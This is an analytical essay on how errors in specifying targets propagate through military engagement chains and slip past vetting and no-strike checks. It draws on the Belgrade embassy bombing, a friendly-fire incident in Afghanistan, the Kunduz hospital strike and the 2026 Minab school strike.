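# How target specification errors propagate through autonomous weapon engagement chains

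## How a target is specified and how the specification reaches a weapon

A target specification is a statement, made by people before a weapon fires, of what the weapon may hit. It can be a coordinate, a named record in a database, a class of object such as "ballistic missile", or a rule about when and where a system may shoot. The engagement chain consists of the steps that follow, in which a person or machine finds the target, identifies it, decides to attack it, fires, guides the weapon and assesses the result. A specification error occurs when the specification does not match what the people who wrote it meant or what they may lawfully attack, and a weapon that works perfectly will still act on it.

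Machines have performed parts of this chain for decades. A 2026 report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which urges Congress to legislate on autonomous weapons, lists several systems that can select and engage targets under set conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. They include the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range; Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system; Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system; and the Harpy class of munitions, which circle over an area and dive on radars. A guided bomb only flies to the location someone has entered. Newer software picks out possible targets from drone video and leaves the decision to people. For all of these systems, a wrong specification raises the same questions about where the error entered, which checks it passed, what multiplied it, and what could have caught it.

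### One target, from file to impact

To target a hypothetical fuel depot that supplies an enemy airfield, American forces would follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for all the US services. A newer edition has replaced the 2018 text, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same cycle and main checks, so the older wording remains a fair guide to the procedure.

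The cycle has six phases and begins with the commander's objective, which in this example is to keep the enemy's aircraft on the ground. In the second phase, analysts study the fuel supply as a system, pick out the depot, give it an identifying number and open an electronic folder for intelligence, imagery, legal notes and any restrictions on attack. The depot starts on a list of candidates and moves to the joint target list once a board approves it. An analyst measures the exact point the bomb should strike. In the third phase, specialists match a weapon to the storage tanks and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. In the fourth, the commander approves a ranked list of targets and planners assign aircraft. The aircrews plan and fly the mission in the fifth phase, and the staff judges what the attack achieved in the sixth.

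This is deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with objects that turn up too late for the planning cycle, usually within the current 24 hours. Suppose a drone crew notices lorries leaving the depot at night. The crew must first *find* them (detect a possible target), then *fix* them (establish what they are and exactly where), and then *track* them (keep them in view). If the crew loses them, it will probably have to fix them again. Staff make most of the decisions in the step the manual calls *target*, when they confirm that an attack would be lawful and useful, look up restrictions, choose a weapon and obtain approval. *Engage* covers the order and the shot. *Assess* is the first estimate of the damage.

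On the day of the attack, the depot also goes through these six steps, but for planned targets the steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For dynamic targets, the Joint Chiefs ask for the same general diligence but accept that staff may know the target in less detail. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete nearly the whole sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process. The two routes therefore tend to fail in different ways. Deliberate targeting leaves more time to check the facts, but also more time for them to change after they are recorded, while dynamic targeting relies on fresh observations that staff have less time to question.

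### Four ways to say what a weapon may hit

So far, the depot has been described in two forms, as a record in a folder and as a measured point, but weapons that choose among objects need two more.

| Form | Example | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Latitude, longitude and elevation of one storage tank | A certified analyst, or an observer or aircrew in a hurry | Minutes to months before the shot |
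| Database record | "Fuel depot", with an identifying number and a folder | Intelligence analysts | Often in peacetime, years ahead |
| Class of object | "Ballistic missile", "radar", "tank" | Engineers who program or train the classifier | During development |
| Firing rule | Engage anything classed as a ballistic missile, in this sector, until midnight | Commanders and their staffs, within limits set by the designers | Before or during an operation |

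The coordinate for a precision weapon is usually what the US services call a joint desired point of impact, a coded three-dimensional point that an analyst has measured against the Earth's surface. The point is only a set of numbers, with no description of the object there, so a bomb that steers by coordinates alone cannot detect a targeting mistake.

A database record describes a target's physical characteristics, such as shape and location, and its functional ones, meaning what it does and how. The Joint Chiefs draw this distinction and warn that function is often difficult to discern, so analysts have to infer it. Function is the most important part of the description because it is very often what makes a building a lawful target. It is also hard to keep current, since a depot can change hands and still look the same. Regional commands keep these records for wars that may never happen,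 and the analyst who wrote an entry may have left long before anyone uses it. The record behind the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was about a decade out of date, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

When the target is a class of object, the specification describes what counts as a target rather than naming a particular object, and the machine applies that description to whatever its sensors detect. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot do this with explicit if-then rules, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that engineers can trace afterwards why such a system behaved as it did. A machine-learning model instead derives its criteria from examples, and nobody writes them down. Its performance can fall sharply when the surroundings differ from the training data. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly over Russia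 or Germany.

Traceable rules can still be wrong if they were written for a different task. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls learning from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse.

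A firing rule pairs a class of target with the conditions for firing at it. In the first phase of the cycle, the commander's guidance sets priorities, criteria for identifying targets and the actions that forces may take. Rules of engagement, the standing directives on when forces may open or continue fire, add limits. How risky a rule is depends heavily on where and when it applies. A rule to shoot at anything that flies like a missile might be tolerable over a stretch of sea closed to traffic but reckless beside an air corridor. Several people shape the rule, and they may never meet. The commander knows the sector but may know little about how loosely the software defines "missile", and the engineer who knows the definition doesn't know where the battery will stand.

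### Specification errors and other faults

Weapons also hit the wrong things because equipment fails. If a camera shows a lorry where there is none, that is a sensor fault, and if a fin jams and the bomb lands 300 metres from the depot, that is a guidance fault. As a rough test, the fault lies in the specification if the same attack would still hit the wrong object with flawless sensors and steering. Swapping two digits of the depot's coordinate is a specification error, because a more accurate bomb would only hit the wrong location more reliably.

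Real incidents can involve more than one type of error. For example, radar interference can make a nonexistent object appear. The sensor is at fault, but the firing rule determines whether the false object leads to a launch. In the opposite case, a radar correctly measures a friendly aircraft's speed and descent, but the software labels the aircraft a missile because its definition of a missile is too broad.

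The damage a specification error can do depends on how many objects it covers. An instance error, such as the swapped digits, affects one target. It may cause several explosions if several weapons are given the same coordinates, but they all occur in one place, and the error ends when someone corrects it. A class error is in a rule or category and can recur with every object that fits. If the software's definition of a missile includes some friendly aircraft, each of those aircraft is at risk when it flies past any battery running that software, until someone changes the definition or restricts its use.

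Errors in database records are usually instance errors, each affecting one building, but several can come from a single class error made earlier. For example, an analyst might mark everything inside an old perimeter fence as part of a military base. The entries look like separate judgements, but one rule produced them all, so correcting one entry leaves the others wrong.

Assessment after the attack is poorly suited to revealing either kind of error. The first assessment confirms that the weapon struck the target and estimates the damage. A bomb that flew to a wrong coordinate still struck the point assigned to it, so this assessment can miss the error. The last phase of the cycle includes an assessment of collateral damage, which might expose the mistake, but only in time to prevent a similar one in later attacks.

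### Whether a person must act before the weapon fires

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, gives the clearest definitions of how people and machines share the decision to fire. The definitions reflect his own usage, and official documents may differ. In semi-automatic mode, the system can propose an engagement but fires only if a human operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it. The combat system represents each moving object as a track, which has a number, a position, a speed and an assigned identity.

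In both semi-automatic and automatic modes, the radar detects the object and the software classifies it. Hawley leaves it to the crew to use outside information and context, which the software lacks, to judge whose aircraft it could be and whether it is hostile. The modes differ in what happens when the crew does nothing. If the crew hesitates, loses track of the situation or disagrees, a semi-automatic system holds its fire, while an automatic one shoots. This default matters a great deal because people who have seconds to understand a situation will often do nothing.

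Two other terms describe the same division of labour. A person in the loop makes all or most of the decisions. A person on the loop sets goals, watches the system and steps in when necessary. Hawley also calls this second role supervisory control. He calls a system fully autonomous only when people can neither guide it nor intervene. He doubts that these categories describe practice very well, because he argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whichever mode is selected.

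Automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine's output, underlies that judgement. It leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice and to miss things the machine fails to report. Hawley's term is "automation misuse", meaning unwarranted trust in automation and over-reliance on it, and he names it as a major contributor to Patriot's shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003. Long stretches of correct operation encourage this over-reliance, because crews stop making checks that have never found a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation go further and argue that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. How often this happens is a question for experiments, but in principle an operator who approves every proposal gives a semi-automatic system the same results as an automatic one after a few seconds' delay.

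Hawley also describes crews who trust the machine too little. An operator who insists on handling each engagement may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, so Hawley considers a high level of automation necessary in that case. Crews therefore cannot distrust every proposal and need to know which ones to check. The display gives them little help when the specification is wrong, because it shows a friendly aircraft with the same label and apparent certainty as a real missile.

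### What the checks test

A proposed target must pass vetting, validation, positive identification and a check against the no-strike list before a weapon is fired at it. Each of these checks covers something different, and none is a general test of whether the target is right.

Vetting asks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. Of the four, it comes closest to looking for specification errors directly, but the 2018 manual makes it optional. The commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet targets that seem to carry a high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. The Joint Chiefs limit vetting to these targets because vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention from the risky ones. But someone has to suspect a target before sending it, so an incorrect record that looks routine is the least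 likely to be vetted. The agencies' assessment describes the risk but does not bind the commander. Other passages in the manual describe targets as vetted and then validated, so a reader who skipped the paragraph on vetting could easily think it compulsory.

Validation is compulsory. A board or similar body checks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. In dynamic targeting, operations staff make the same checks during the *target* step. These checks assess the target as the folder describes it. An enemy military fuel depot will generally pass, so if the folder describes a depot that no longer exists, the lawyers and officers can reason soundly and still approve it. Just Security makes this point about Minab, arguing that a legal review based on the same outdated classification would not have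 exposed the error.

The law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is not civilian, a duty that Just Security treats as binding customary law. The Joint Chiefs' 2018 manual requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Just Security also reads the manual as requiring current target data and validation of inherited database labels. That reading is sensible as law, but the manual is less specific. The passages cited restate the legal test, including the words "circumstances ruling at the time", and set no maximum age for a record. An officer could therefore follow the manual's steps in good faith without learning when anyone last observed the target.

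In positive identification, people or sensors establish what an object is by observing its appearance, its electronic emissions, or its reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. In dynamic targeting, positive identification is an output of the *fix* step, so an attack should not go ahead without it. It works well for telling a tank from a bus, but is much less reliable for determining an object's function. A drone crew can confirm that a building has the shape and position given in the target folder and still not know who works inside. Similarly, a missing IFF reply does not establish that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

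Allies have not agreed on when forces must positively identify a planned target. In a reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, Italy held that forces must acquire positive identification during mission execution only in dynamic targeting, so a planned target would need no fresh identification on the day. The Joint Chiefs call for particular attention to identification during execution, because the situation changes, and add combat identification, which continues during the engagement. Forces have little opportunity to do either when they launch a cruise missile at a fixed building from hundreds of kilometres away.

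The no-strike list records places and other entities that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Some entries rest on law and others on policy, so attacking a listed entity does not always violate the law. One member state made this point in its reservations to the 2016 NATO doctrine. Checking the list is a standard part of the *target* step, and American commanders must have an object removed from the list before they can authorise a strike on it. The list protects a place only if someone has added it, so a search will not find a school that nobody registered.

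The no-strike list is also not fully independent of the target files. In 2018 the same national database, the Modernized Integrated Database, held the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders, and copied its contents among hundreds of nodes. Sharing a database lets corrections spread quickly and stops units from working with private versions, but one mistaken belief can still shape both entries. If analysts wrongly think a building is a barracks, they will list it as a target and leave it off the no-strike list, so an officer who compares the two will find no conflict. This is a common-cause error, in which several checks miss the same mistake because they rely on the same source. The Joint Chiefs warned of a related danger with automated data feeds, which is that commanders could make risky decisions based on inaccurate or expired information that no expert had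 reviewed.

None of the four checks specifies what to do when the evidence is ambiguous. A later edition of the NATO doctrine included a presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might require more certainty than combat allows. Just Security, by contrast, cites the Pentagon's own law of war manual for the view that schools are presumed civilian. The dispute matters only if someone has doubts about a target, and a specification error can pass through the whole chain without anyone doubting it.

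Suppose the enemy's air force abandoned the depot six years ago and a dairy took over the tanks, but the target record still lists the site as a fuel depot. Nobody requests vetting, because a fuel depot next to an airfield looks straightforward. The validation board approves an attack on aviation fuel. The no-strike list has no entry for the dairy, and the drone crew sees tanks of the right size in the right place. The analyst measures the coordinate correctly, the bomb hits it, and the first assessment reports a destroyed tank. Meanwhile, copies of the old record have reached every command that might plan another attack on the airfield's fuel supply. Watching the gate for an hour could have exposed the mistake, but only if someone had a reason to question why lorries at a fuel depot were carrying milk.

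## Wrong coordinates in guided weapons: Belgrade 1999, Afghanistan 2001 and Kunduz 2015

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, and the crew had been ordered to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a government office about 300 metres away that was involved in buying for the military. The bombs were Joint Direct Attack Munitions, which steer to a coordinate by satellite navigation.

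In Afghanistan in 2001, an American air controller mistakenly sent a bomber his own position. In the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, an American gunship crew received the correct target coordinates but attacked a hospital instead.

### A location worked out from street numbers

CIA officers began to consider the directorate as a target in March 1999. They had its address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in the district of New Belgrade, and in mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington began converting the address into a coordinate. The officer used three maps, two commercial ones from 1989 and 1996 and a US government one from 1997. None marked the directorate or showed the Chinese embassy at its 1999 site, where the government map had an unidentified building.

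Pickering (1999) explained to the Chinese government, in *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17*, that the officer began with three buildings that the maps did label: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti, and their street addresses were known. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that each line would have the same house number at both ends.

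The method works only if houses on parallel streets are numbered in the same sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides, and the sequence continues when a street changes its name. Several of these assumptions were false in New Belgrade. If numbering starts at the north end of one street and the south end of the next, for example, the method leads to a building at the wrong end of the road. In this case it led to the embassy, which was on a small side street.

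In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, his testimony to Congress as head of the CIA, Tenet (1999) called the techniques "intersection" and "resection". The US military teaches them for land navigation. They give only an approximate location, which is often good enough for a soldier on foot, who can check the address on arrival.

The error therefore entered at a single step. The target folder named an organisation that the United States considered a lawful target and gave its correct street address, but the coordinate was wrong.

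### An embassy missing from the no-strike list

The Chinese embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but in 1999 every US military and intelligence database that contained the embassy still listed it at the old site, about four miles away. The new address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the building several times. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the correct address, but it was mainly about something else, and nobody copied the address into a database.

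Tenet explained that analysts built the databases to catalogue targets, and embassies are not targets. He also admitted that the CIA had neglected database work for years, so the records most useful for preventing a mistake got the least attention. Managers cut this work first when money was short, and the staff who did it found it unrewarding.

Pickering acknowledged that the target and no-strike databases "were not independently constructed", so the old address had spread from one to another. This is the common-cause error described earlier. An old database entry also led to the 2026 school strike in Minab.

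Tenet called the inadequate databases the "critical linchpin" of the failure and said that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake. That is probably true, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. Searching the no-strike list shows whether a protected place stands at the coordinate, not whether the intended target does. If the street-number method had led to an ordinary office block, a search of even a perfect list would have found nothing, and the bombs would still have hit the wrong building. The method of finding the location therefore seems the more basic fault, and Pickering put it first.

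### Why the reviews did not find the error

The CIA held three meetings on the proposed target, but nobody described or questioned how the officer had found the location, so the agency sent out the package without any caution about it. Reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff in Washington then assumed the location was reliable.

The CIA had little experience nominating targets. According to The Independent, the directorate was the only target the agency nominated during the war. Tenet said the CIA did not normally put together target packages by itself and had no written procedure for doing so.

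European Command checked the coordinate against a database, but this only compared the number on the target's data sheet with the number an analyst at the government mapping agency had entered there. Tenet called this process circular. It could catch a typing mistake in one of the numbers, but it couldn't show that the original location was wrong.

John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, testified beside Tenet that the approval process examined whether the organisation was a legitimate target, how its loss would affect the war, and how to limit damage nearby. Officials scheduled the attack for midnight partly so that an athletic facility close to the building would be empty. The process did not normally include checking whether the coordinate was correct.

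Hamre thought this omission mattered more for office buildings than for targets such as oil refineries. Few things look like an oil refinery, so an analyst who sees one on a satellite image has good reason to think the location is right, whereas an office building looks much like its neighbours. The analysts who studied images of the embassy saw no flags or seals, and the building was about what they expected a procurement office to look like.

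Past success also made the reviewers less careful. Hamre said that the system had correctly located 99.9 percent of the campaign's more than 900 targets, and Pickering partly blamed the failure on the confidence that earlier correct locations had created. Hawley described the same effect among Patriot crews.

Afterwards Hamre promised that folders for hard-to-identify targets, such as offices in cities, would state how analysts had found the location and how confident they were in it. He said that officials would not have carried out the Belgrade strike if they had known the method used there. Government agencies also promised to report when foreign embassies moved, but this helps prevent only mistaken strikes on embassies.

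### The officer who had doubts

One CIA officer suspected the location was wrong. Targeting was not part of his job, and he learned of the nomination by chance. He remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the directorate's headquarters a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he called an officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support his view, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course.

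He learned that the military had put the directorate on its target list only when he returned to his office on Friday 7 May. The strike was due that night. He could not reach the man he had spoken to on Tuesday, and another officer in Naples told him that the bomber was already on its way.

He tried to explain his concern, but the officers in Europe later said they understood him to mean that the building, even if it was not the headquarters, was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Accounts of the calls conflict. After his staff interviewed both sides, the chairman of the House intelligence committee said the problem appeared to be simple miscommunication. The officer's doubt never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack, and he himself did not know that the building was an embassy.

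A rule suspending a planned attack whenever there is any unresolved doubt about the location could have prevented the bombing. The directorate's offices were not going to move, so a delay of a day or two would have done little harm. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the committee, fairly pointed out that even if this officer had stopped the bombing, it would not have shown that the system worked, because he was involved only by accident.

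Neither Tenet nor Pickering reported what happened to the man who had raised the doubts. The committee had agreed to keep names out of the public hearing, and Tenet's review of individual responsibility was not yet finished. Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* reports that the CIA fired one officer after an investigation, but does not identify the officer as that man.

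The Chinese government never accepted this account. *The Independent* reported that Beijing rejected Pickering's explanation, and in October 1999 *The Observer* and *Politiken* published a joint investigation concluding that the attack was deliberate. If they were right, there was no specification error. Although the American account is detailed and unflattering to the agencies that gave it, and House committee staff reviewed the original targeting documents, it comes from the government that dropped the bombs.

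### How precision changes the effect of a wrong coordinate

A simple model shows what accurate guidance does to a mistake of this kind. Engineers describe a bomb's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions and follow a bell curve, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance *r* of the aim point is

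1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²).

Suppose an analyst has picked the wrong building, and any bomb that lands within 20 metres of its centre will destroy it. With a CEP of 100 metres, each bomb has about a 3 percent chance of destroying the building, and five bombs together have about a 13 percent chance. With a CEP of 10 metres, each bomb has a 94 percent chance, and five are almost certain to succeed. These figures are illustrative, but the effect of accuracy is large for any realistic numbers.

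In the same model, an inaccurate bomb aimed at a building 300 metres from the intended target has less than one chance in 10,000 of landing within 20 metres of that target. It will probably land on something else in the neighbourhood. Accurate guidance therefore makes the surroundings safer, but it also makes the destruction of whatever stands at the coordinate close to certain. Pickering said the bombs in Belgrade hit no other building in the immediate vicinity.

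Dropping more bombs helps when misses are independent, because one bomb may hit if another misses, but it does not protect against a wrong coordinate that every bomb shares, as all five did here.

### A new battery in Afghanistan

Officials had about three weeks to find the Belgrade error, but on 5 December 2001 an air controller near Kandahar had minutes to find one. He was with American special forces escorting Hamid Karzai, who was about to become Afghanistan's interim prime minister. The Americans had set up a command post in the village of Showali Kowt and called for air strikes on Taliban fighters who remained on ridges across the river.

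*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), a *Washington Post* report, bases its account of the events on an unnamed senior defence official. The controller used a handheld satellite navigation receiver, which soldiers called a "plugger", to calculate the Taliban's position. He first did so for a Navy F/A-18, in degrees, minutes and seconds. The crew of an approaching B-52 needed the position in decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result. Then the receiver's battery died. After he replaced it, the receiver displayed the coordinates of its own location. He did not know that it was designed to do this, and he sent those coordinates to the bomber.

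The crew dropped one satellite-guided bomb, which landed on the command post. It killed three American soldiers and wounded about 20, and flying glass cut Karzai's face. The number of Afghan dead is less certain. *Defense Department Report, December 5* (2001) gave five, while the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* put the figure at about 25, citing local fighters and Karzai's brother. A US Central Command spokesman told the newspaper that he had no reason to challenge the higher number.

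The cause of the Afghanistan error is less well established than that of the Belgrade one. The explanation comes from anonymous defence officials who spoke to the two newspapers before the military released its investigation. The accounts agree on the main point, that the receiver displayed its own position after a battery change and the controller passed it on.

The mistake was hard to notice because the number was a valid coordinate in the format the bomber crew had requested, and it referred to a place in the right part of Afghanistan, a short distance from the fighting. The use of two formats also made the positions hard to compare. In an invented example, the Taliban are at latitude 31° 45′ 47″ and the Americans are at 31° 45′ 00″, about 1.4 kilometres to the south. The American latitude is 31.750 in decimal degrees, and few people under fire would see at a glance that this does not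 match 31° 45′ 47″. The conversion is simple, since dividing the minutes by 60 and the seconds by 3,600 and adding both to the degrees gives 31.763 for the Taliban position.

It makes sense for a navigation device to show its own position when it starts up, because a lost soldier wants to know where he is. This became dangerous when soldiers also used the device to work out where to drop bombs. The official told Loeb that it was "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and concluded that troops needed better training on the equipment. A different design might have helped more. If the receiver had started with a blank target field, or clearly labelled the number as the user's own location, the controller would not have had to remember which position it showed at startup.

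### The right coordinate and the wrong building in Kunduz

In Kunduz, the error began after someone on the ground had specified the target correctly. The Taliban seized most of the city in late September 2015. On 29 September, the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (MSF) sent the coordinates of its trauma hospital there to several American and NATO recipients. The military's no-strike database, the protection that had failed in Belgrade, listed the hospital correctly, according to U.S. Central Command's 2016 *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

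On the night of 2 October, Afghan special forces planned to clear a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security, the Afghan intelligence service. They believed insurgents occupied it and asked the Americans for air support. The aircraft was an AC-130, a gunship that circles over an area while its crew aims and fires its guns.

The crew lost several safeguards before they reached the city. Campbell (2015), then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the findings in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops in another fight, so the crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike information that would have shown them the hospital. Commanders then diverted it to Kunduz. On the way, an electronics fault cut off the aircraft's video, email and electronic messages. Near the city, the crew believed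 someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the area, where some targeting systems were less accurate.

The American air controller on the ground gave the crew the correct coordinates of the intelligence headquarters. The crew entered them, but at that distance the degraded sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew could see that a field was not the target, so they looked for the building. Afghan forces had described the headquarters to the American commander, and the controller had passed the description to the crew. The nearest large building, a hospital, roughly matched it, and in the dark the crew saw no sign that it was a hospital.

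The crew knew that something was wrong and reasonably looked for an explanation, since firing at the coordinate would have destroyed a field. They made the mistake of trusting the description when the coordinate didn't match what they saw. Unlike a coordinate, a description such as "large building" fits many places, and no one on the ground realised that the crew had changed the target specification from a coordinate to a description.

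Then the gunship returned to its normal orbit and its targeting system lined up correctly with the intelligence building. This was the best chance to stop the attack, because the crew now had two candidate buildings, one that matched the coordinate and one they had chosen from a description. Campbell said they were fixated on the description and did not rely on the coordinate. Central Command's summary adds that they turned the aircraft's weapons back to the building they had viewed first.

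The sequence began with a sensor fault, but the sensors worked once the aircraft returned to its normal orbit. After that, only the crew's understanding of the target was wrong, which made it a specification error.

The crew also saw no hostile activity at the hospital, which gave them another reason for doubt. The American commander could not see either building from the police compound where he was, and he relied mainly on information from the Afghan forces. He asked the crew, through the controller, to attack the building they believed was the intelligence headquarters. Investigators found that he lacked the authority to order the attack under the circumstances.

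One minute before firing, the crew told their headquarters at Bagram Airfield that they were about to engage and gave the coordinates of the building in their sights, which was the hospital. The staff at Bagram knew the hospital's location and had access to the no-strike list, but nobody recognized the coordinates as the hospital's. They had no video from the aircraft, and they believed that troops on the ground needed immediate protection. Campbell also said there was no single system for comparing proposed targets with the no-strike list.

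Comparing coordinates by eye is difficult because a hospital covers a large area. The crew may measure one corner while the list records the front gate, so the last digits differ even though both sets of coordinates refer to the same hospital. A useful check has to search for every protected place within some distance of the target. A computer can do that in a fraction of a second, but a duty officer with a list and one minute will probably miss a nearby hospital.

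The gunship began firing at 2:08 a.m., and hospital staff were calling American officials by about 2:20. Officers did not understand what was happening until about 2:37, partly because it was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital. Campbell said that the aircraft had already stopped firing by then, but U.S. Central Command said that the ground commander halted the attack after realising what was happening. Either way, the calls came too late to prevent most of the damage. The first official count was 30 dead and 37 injured, and Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

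### Read-backs and coordinate checks

People who pass coordinates by radio often use a read-back, in which the receiver repeats the numbers so the sender can check them. For each attack, the table gives the likely result of this check and four others if someone had done them beforehand.

| Check | Belgrade | Afghanistan | Kunduz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew repeats the numbers it received | Numbers match | Numbers match the receiver's screen | Numbers match |
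| Crew reports the coordinates of the building in its sights | Not applicable: the crew aimed by coordinate alone | Not applicable: the crew aimed by coordinate alone | Shows an error of about 400 metres |
| Someone measures the distance to friendly troops | No warning | Shows a distance of about zero | Probably no warning |
| Someone searches the no-strike list | Finds no embassy at the coordinate | Probably finds nothing | Finds the hospital |
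| A second person finds the location from another source | Shows an error of about 300 metres | Shows that the target is the command post | Shows that the crew has the wrong building |

An ordinary read-back would not have caught the error in any of the three cases, because it detects only mistakes in transmission and the numbers arrived intact. In Afghanistan, the bomber crew would have repeated the American position, and the controller would have seen the same digits on his receiver and confirmed them. To find the error, he would have had to compare the read-back with a map, with the position he had recorded before the battery died, or with a conversion of the coordinates he had just given the F/A-18.

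A minimum-distance check suits that case better. The crew or their computer compares the target's coordinates with the position of the nearest friendly troops and warns if the two are too close. Here the distance would have been zero or nearly so. The check would have worked even if the controller had read both positions from the same receiver, because the two positions would have been identical.

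Its weakness is false alarms. Troops often ask for bombs close to their own position because the enemy is there, and crews who get a warning every time will soon learn to ignore it. A separate alarm for distances close to zero would avoid most of these false alarms, because soldiers almost never want a bomb on their own command post. But the alarm depends on knowing where all the friendly troops are, including allies who may not report their position.

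In Kunduz, the crew measured the coordinates of the hospital they were targeting and sent them to Bagram. If they had also read them to the controller, and he had compared them with the coordinates he had given, he would have found a difference of about 400 metres. Repeating his own coordinates back to him would not have revealed the error, because the crew had received them correctly. Comparing the two sets would have taken less than a minute and required neither a video link nor a copy of the no-strike list.

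The Belgrade crew had no comparable opportunity. They flew at night, too high and too fast to make out a flag, and the error had been in the target folder for weeks. Only someone who located the directorate by different means, such as asking a diplomat who had served in the city, could have found the error. Such checks take time, and no military can do them for every target in a large campaign. Hamre proposed recording the method and the confidence behind each difficult location, which would at least help reviewers decide which ones to check.

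## An outdated database record: the Minab school strike of 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. By most counts more than 150 people died, the majority of them children. The school shared a block with buildings of the naval arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once stood inside the base. American targeting records still described it as part of the base.

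Unlike the Belgrade target folder, which gave the wrong location for the right organisation, the Minab record led to the building it described, but the description was about ten years old. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data. The agency, which helps the military develop targets, had passed on a "target coding" that labelled the school building a military target. This was a specification error, because a missile with flawless guidance would still have hit the school.

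Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media gave the highest, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In March, Iranian officials had said that at least 175 people died, and an Associated Press story in Hürriyet Daily News had put the toll at over 165. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September investigation, which found that at least 123 children died. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the conflict research group Airwars gives the lowest figure, more than 100 schoolchildren whom it has documented by name and age.

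These figures cannot all be right, since the Iranian count of children alone is higher than the UN mission's total. The Airwars figure is best read as a minimum, because a list of names leaves out anyone researchers could not identify.

### What officials have confirmed

The US government has said very little on the record. The Pentagon says its investigation is ongoing, and senior officials there have said they assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom they have not named. President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. In July he told Fox News "it is possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was the cause, but he doubted that a report could be conclusive.

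The general submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress and an unnamed official who spoke to CNN. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported on the pressure in Congress to publish them in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) adds from the same story that the report had been nearly finished for months. EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished on 23 October. The Pentagon appears not to have released the report by early December, although no official statement confirms its status.

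There is evidence from outside the Pentagon that the missile was American. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school that day. Only a few American allies own Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The UN mission reported grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

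Why the missile went to the school is much less certain. Almost everything known about the records, the warnings and the software comes from officials who spoke anonymously, some of whom were describing a document that nobody outside the government has been able to check. Several news organisations agree on the outline, but they may have talked to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The officials also have reason to shift blame, intelligence officers to the commanders who used the data and commanders to the data itself.

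### How the record went out of date

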